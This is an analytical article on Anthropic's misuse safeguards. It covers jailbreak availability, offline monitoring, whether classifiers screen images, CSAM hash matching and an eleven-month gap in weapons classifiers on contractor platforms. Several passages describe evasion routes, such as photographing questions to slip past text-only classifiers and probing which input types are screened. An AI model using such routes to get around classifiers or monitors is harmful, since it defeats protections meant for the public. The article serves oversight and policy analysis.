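Anthropic expected that effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most 10–20% of days, which is at most 6 to 12 days of a 60-day project. A novice who needs new advice after each failed experiment would often have to wait, but one who could ask every question at once would need only one day of access. The estimate is reassuring only if Anthropic is right that novices need help throughout a project.

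A small trial supports the claim that jailbreaks make answers worse. Anthropic gave 24 people with no biology experience up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. One group had only the internet, another had a model without safeguards, and a third had the model with safeguards and a working jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, even though it got an extra day because of technical problems. The group with the unprotected model did significantly better. The trial had only eight people in each group and tested one jailbreak, so, as Anthropic warns, it can't rule out that a better jailbreak would help.

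Anthropic also planned to catch some misuse with offline monitors, which review conversations after the model has answered. These can outperform real-time classifiers because nobody is waiting for them and they can use more computing. In October 2024, the company outlined a cascade in which a small model might scan conversations and pass suspicious ones to a larger model, according to its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). Offline monitoring suits a threat that unfolds over weeks, because checking even a small sample of requests is likely to catch a persistent user eventually.

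By February 2026, however, Anthropic had "de-emphasized" offline monitoring because it hadn't found the results actionable enough. The company still paid outsiders to find jailbreaks and searched public forums and black markets for them. Those measures can reveal a technique but are less likely to identify someone quietly using it. An operator that cites later review to justify light real-time screening should check that the review still takes place.

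### Whether the argument covers photos

Anthropic's safeguards report doesn't specify whether the classifiers process images. It describes them as monitoring "model inputs and outputs" without listing the types of input. The report refers to images only indirectly. A footnote on jailbreaks cites research on altered pictures, and one of the tests, the Virology Capabilities Test, includes images.

The classifiers that Anthropic was preparing for release blocked 72.3% of the questions or answers in that test. They blocked 64.6% in a text benchmark of hazardous knowledge and 100% in an internal trial about planning an attack. Anthropic didn't expect to block everything in the two public tests, because the tests' developers had left out the most dangerous questions. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the classifiers received any images, and the words of a virology question may be enough to trigger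 them, so the 72.3% isn't evidence that they can interpret images.

The threat model implies that photos need some kind of check. If the classifiers ignored images, a user could photograph every question instead of typing it. This method would work on any question without making the answers worse, so it would count as a highly effective universal jailbreak under Anthropic's definition. Anthropic's output classifiers would close much of this gap, so checking only the text of inputs and outputs could be adequate for weapons questions, provided that the answers reveal what they are about.

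Anthropic's argument doesn't work for harms that take only one exchange. Someone asking how many pills in a photographed bottle would be an overdose needs one answer, not weeks of guidance. Identifying a stranger from a picture also causes harm at once. For these cases, a company that screens only text would have to show that its model refuses such requests or that its answer check catches them.

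### What the frameworks require

Anthropic's later policies describe the same approach. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the company promises classifiers "at least as robust" as the first ones. It also recommends that every leading developer make "a strong argument" that its products won't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That argument would presumably have to cover photos if the developer's model accepts them, but the policy's table of planned protections doesn't mention input types.

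The range of harms covered has changed more than the description of the inputs screened. In February 2026, Anthropic had not extended its classifiers to every use that could help an expert team develop a novel weapon. It feared that extending them would hold back beneficial research in the life sciences, and it was unsure whether the benefits of wider blocking would outweigh the harm to society. In its July policy, Anthropic promises to apply protections at least as strong as the existing ones to a wider set of uses.

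Anthropic is more specific about images in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), which describes a system that compares uploaded images with databases of known CSAM. The report also describes other classifiers, which are Claude models that look for breaches of the company's rules "across user interactions". Claude can process images, so these classifiers could in principle screen them too, but the report doesn't specify whether they do.

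| Document | Harms covered | What it specifies about inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, safeguards report, May 2025 | Weapons, with a focus on biology | Inputs and outputs, no types named |
| Anthropic, Risk Report on known chemical and biological weapons, February 2026 | Weapons, with priority for possible pandemics | Inputs and outputs, no types named |
| Anthropic, planned protections, July 2026 | Known and novel chemical and biological weapons | Not mentioned |
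| Anthropic, EU overview, February 2026 | Breaches of its usage policy | "User interactions", no types named |
| The same EU overview | CSAM | Uploaded images |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also link safeguards to dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Such a framework can require strong safeguards without specifying which attachments to screen.

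The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, addresses coverage more directly. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models and asks signatories to evaluate them in the modalities, or types of input and output, relevant to each risk. It is looser about safeguards, listing monitoring or filtering of inputs or outputs among several possible measures. A signatory could therefore meet the code without screening every type of upload if it could show that its other safeguards were adequate.

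#### Who judges the argument

In 2025 Anthropic wrote the standard, chose how to interpret it and decided that it had complied. The company would prefer third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is good enough. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, has been able to request an outside review of its risk reports. In June, Anthropic (2026) went further and proposed requiring developers of the most capable models to use external evaluators and to disclose test results, risks and incidents.

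### Why CSAM is different

Companies that publish little about screening other uploads often still disclose that they screen images for CSAM. The file itself is illegal, so refusing the request or checking the model's answer doesn't solve the problem. Matching a file against known images also requires no judgement about context, whereas checking a photo of a knife or a medicine bottle does.

US law also requires a provider that learns of apparent CSAM on its service to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a clearinghouse that passes reports to the police. The law doesn't require providers to search for such material, so a company that never checks its uploads may have little to report. Screening for CSAM is therefore partly voluntary, but it costs little and is hard to argue against.

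#### How a fingerprint match works

The simplest digital fingerprint is a string of characters computed from every byte of a file. It identifies exact copies, but changing a single pixel produces a completely different string. Perceptual hashing can also match slightly altered copies. One basic version shrinks a picture to a small grid of grey squares, compares the brightness of neighbouring squares, and records a 1 or a 0 for each comparison. A resized or recompressed copy produces nearly the same sequence, so the software reports a match if two fingerprints differ in only a few positions.

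The length of the fingerprint determines how often unrelated pictures match by accident. If each fingerprint has n bits, every bit is random, and the software allows up to d differences, the chance that two unrelated pictures match is

P = (C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + ... + C(n, d)) / 2^n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of n. With 64 bits and up to 8 differences, P is about 1 in 3.6 billion. Comparing the example service's 80,000 daily photos with a list of one million known images takes 80 billion comparisons, so about 22 photos a day would match by accident. With 256 bits and up to 32 differences, the same proportion, there would be practically no accidental matches.

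Real pictures aren't random, and blank pages or plain backgrounds can produce similar fingerprints, so a provider still needs a strict matching threshold. Ideally, a person also confirms the match before anyone reports a user to the authorities.

Comparing one 256-bit fingerprint with a million others takes roughly 12 million simple operations, assuming three for each 64-bit piece. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs more than 600,000 times as many operations to screen one picture.

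Heavily altered copies may differ too much from the original to be matched. New pictures still need a classifier, which makes more mistakes than matching does because it has to judge what the picture shows.

#### What Anthropic's reports add up to

Anthropic sent NCMEC 15,079 reports between January and June 2026, about 83 a day, according to its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026). Hash matching accounted for 12,614 of them, or 84%. A classifier for new material accounted for 2,018, and another 193 concerned grooming, trafficking or similar abuse. These categories add up to 14,825, leaving 254 reports unexplained.

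The classifier added about one report for every six from hash matching, so a service that used only hash matching would have missed a substantial number of cases. These figures are some of the best public evidence that screening uploads finds harm that checking answers can't deal with. But they don't show how much the two systems missed, and Anthropic doesn't publish the number of images it checked, so outsiders can't calculate a base rate.

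Anthropic also limits the commitment to checks on its "first-party services", and it uses almost the same words in its EU document. Customers can also use Claude through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Anthropic doesn't mention image checks there in either statement, though the cloud companies may run their own. A developer who takes uploads through one of those clouds needs to ask who does the matching, because images may go unchecked if each party assumes another is checking them.

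### Eleven months without the weapons classifiers

In its second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a gap between its stated and actual coverage. Its biological-weapons classifiers had not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed the classifiers, until April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

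The gap was in coverage of a traffic source, not an input type. It went unnoticed because a setting meant for internal use turned off both blocking and logging, so no flagged conversation reached a reviewer. Outside vendors, rather than Anthropic, had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors had no screening that could have stopped even a low-skilled attacker. Anthropic believes such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors before April 2026.

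The gap affected a group of contractors nearly five times as large as the number of exemptions Anthropic had counted in February, which was up to 10,000 at one company and a few hundred elsewhere. The contractors had no exemption process. In 2025 Anthropic had written that if its output classifiers went down and the model answered harmful questions, it would treat the outage as somewhat worse than a period with a universal jailbreak available, and that it expected such events to be rare. On the contractor platforms, the equivalent of such an outage had lasted as long as the safeguards had existed.

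#### How much harm came of it

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 review every message people sent during those eleven months, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from contractors whom Anthropic had asked to test the models with harmful requests. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 chosen at random from the contractors' transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, although The Next Web reports that a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

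This is reassuring but not conclusive. If none of 30 random transcripts shows misuse, up to about 35 of the 378 could still show it at the usual 95% confidence level. Reviewing flagged transcripts also can't reveal how many harmful ones Claude Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short, which fits its view that weapons makers need sustained help.

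Anthropic nevertheless now thinks that it should have rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "low" in February, rather than "very low". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) called this a "quiet retroactive downgrade". Anthropic also concluded that similar problems it doesn't know about are now more likely.

#### Why its tests missed the gap

In February Anthropic had described a sensible test for gaps. It regularly sent identical sets of prompts through Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service, and checked that the classifiers blocked the same content on each. Such a test finds failures only on the routes it includes, and this one left out the contractor platforms. The company later acknowledged that its February report hadn't considered them as a source of risk.

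An input type can go unchecked in the same way. If every test prompt is typed, the test will pass even when a fault stops the classifiers from receiving photos. Anthropic doesn't specify whether its test prompts include images. It was wrong about part of its traffic for most of a year, so its general statement about "inputs and outputs" shouldn't be treated as proof that every input gets checked. The contractor gap is not evidence, however, that photos go unchecked on Claude.

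### How much providers should publish

Critics want providers to publish which inputs they screen and how well the screens work, because customers and the public otherwise have to take coverage on trust. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, credits Anthropic's risk reports with making the company more transparent, but notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they still rely largely on self-reporting. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) welcomed the August disclosures, some of which he found alarming, on the assumption that the company wasn't "silently omitting the worst of it". He also noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust hadn't used its power to request an outside review, and thought it should do so next time.

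Operators can't use Anthropic's ban figures to estimate a false-positive rate for images, because the figures don't separate bans caused by photos from those caused by text, or classifier flags from other reasons such as living in an unsupported country. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, so about 11% of appeals succeeded. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong equally often, the total would be about 1.2 million mistakes. But people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal, so the true number may be far lower.

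Providers reply that publishing details would help attackers. Anthropic withheld specifics of the threats it had prioritised "to avoid inadvertently increasing the likelihood of attempted misuse." Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* says the company removed some passages from the public version because they would directly increase the risk of misuse, and others because they would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. The February 2026 Risk Report leaves out a whole subsection on protections against weapons misuse, so Anthropic's decision not to publish some material may partly explain why the report doesn't mention images.

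#### Input types and performance figures

The reply is persuasive for some details but weak for the list of input types a service screens. An attacker can find out whether a service screens photos by sending the same request typed and photographed, which takes a few attempts and risks the loss of an account. An honest customer can run the same test, but has to repeat it for every input type and category, and again whenever the provider updates its system. Keeping the list secret therefore makes more work for customers than for attackers.

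Providers have also shown that they can publish this much. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and OpenAI all document which inputs their commercial filters accept and some that they don't. Anthropic discloses that it matches uploaded images against known CSAM and names the products where it does so.

Performance figures are more sensitive. With a table of recall for each category and input type, an attacker would know which combination to try first. The weakest combination is much harder to find by experiment, because measuring recall takes many harmful requests and each one may lead to a ban. Even so, Anthropic published its block rates on two public tests without revealing much that an attacker could use. A false-positive rate on ordinary traffic would be safer still to publish, since it shows how often the system wrongly flags harmless requests and very little about what it misses.

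Disclosing that a classifier ignores recordings while the gap is still open would invite people to use recordings to evade it. Anthropic disclosed the contractor gap about four months after closing it, which avoided that problem but left customers and regulators relying on a risk rating that Anthropic later corrected.

#### Showing outsiders what the public can't see

Sensitive details can go to independent reviewers instead. For its pilot report, Anthropic gave the removed passages to an internal review team and to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and asked both whether the removals were appropriate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns the February 2026 report, lists among its evidence an earlier version with five passages that the public can't read. These reviews dealt with other risks, but a reviewer could test weapons classifiers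 with photographed and spoken requests under the same arrangement.

A company can also have a model review its report, as Anthropic did in August when it gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked whether the draft left out too much. According to The Next Web, the review included the criticism that Anthropic could have published an abstracted account of one incident instead of removing it entirely. The review also included a disclosure of the model's conflict of interest. A company's own model can't replace a reviewer who doesn't depend on the company.

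Disclosure also puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, because one that looks for gaps and reports them appears less safe than one that doesn't look. Anthropic says it publishes its failures partly to prompt other developers to check for the same problems, but The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Unless all providers are required to disclose, customers who compare their public records may favour the ones that publish least.
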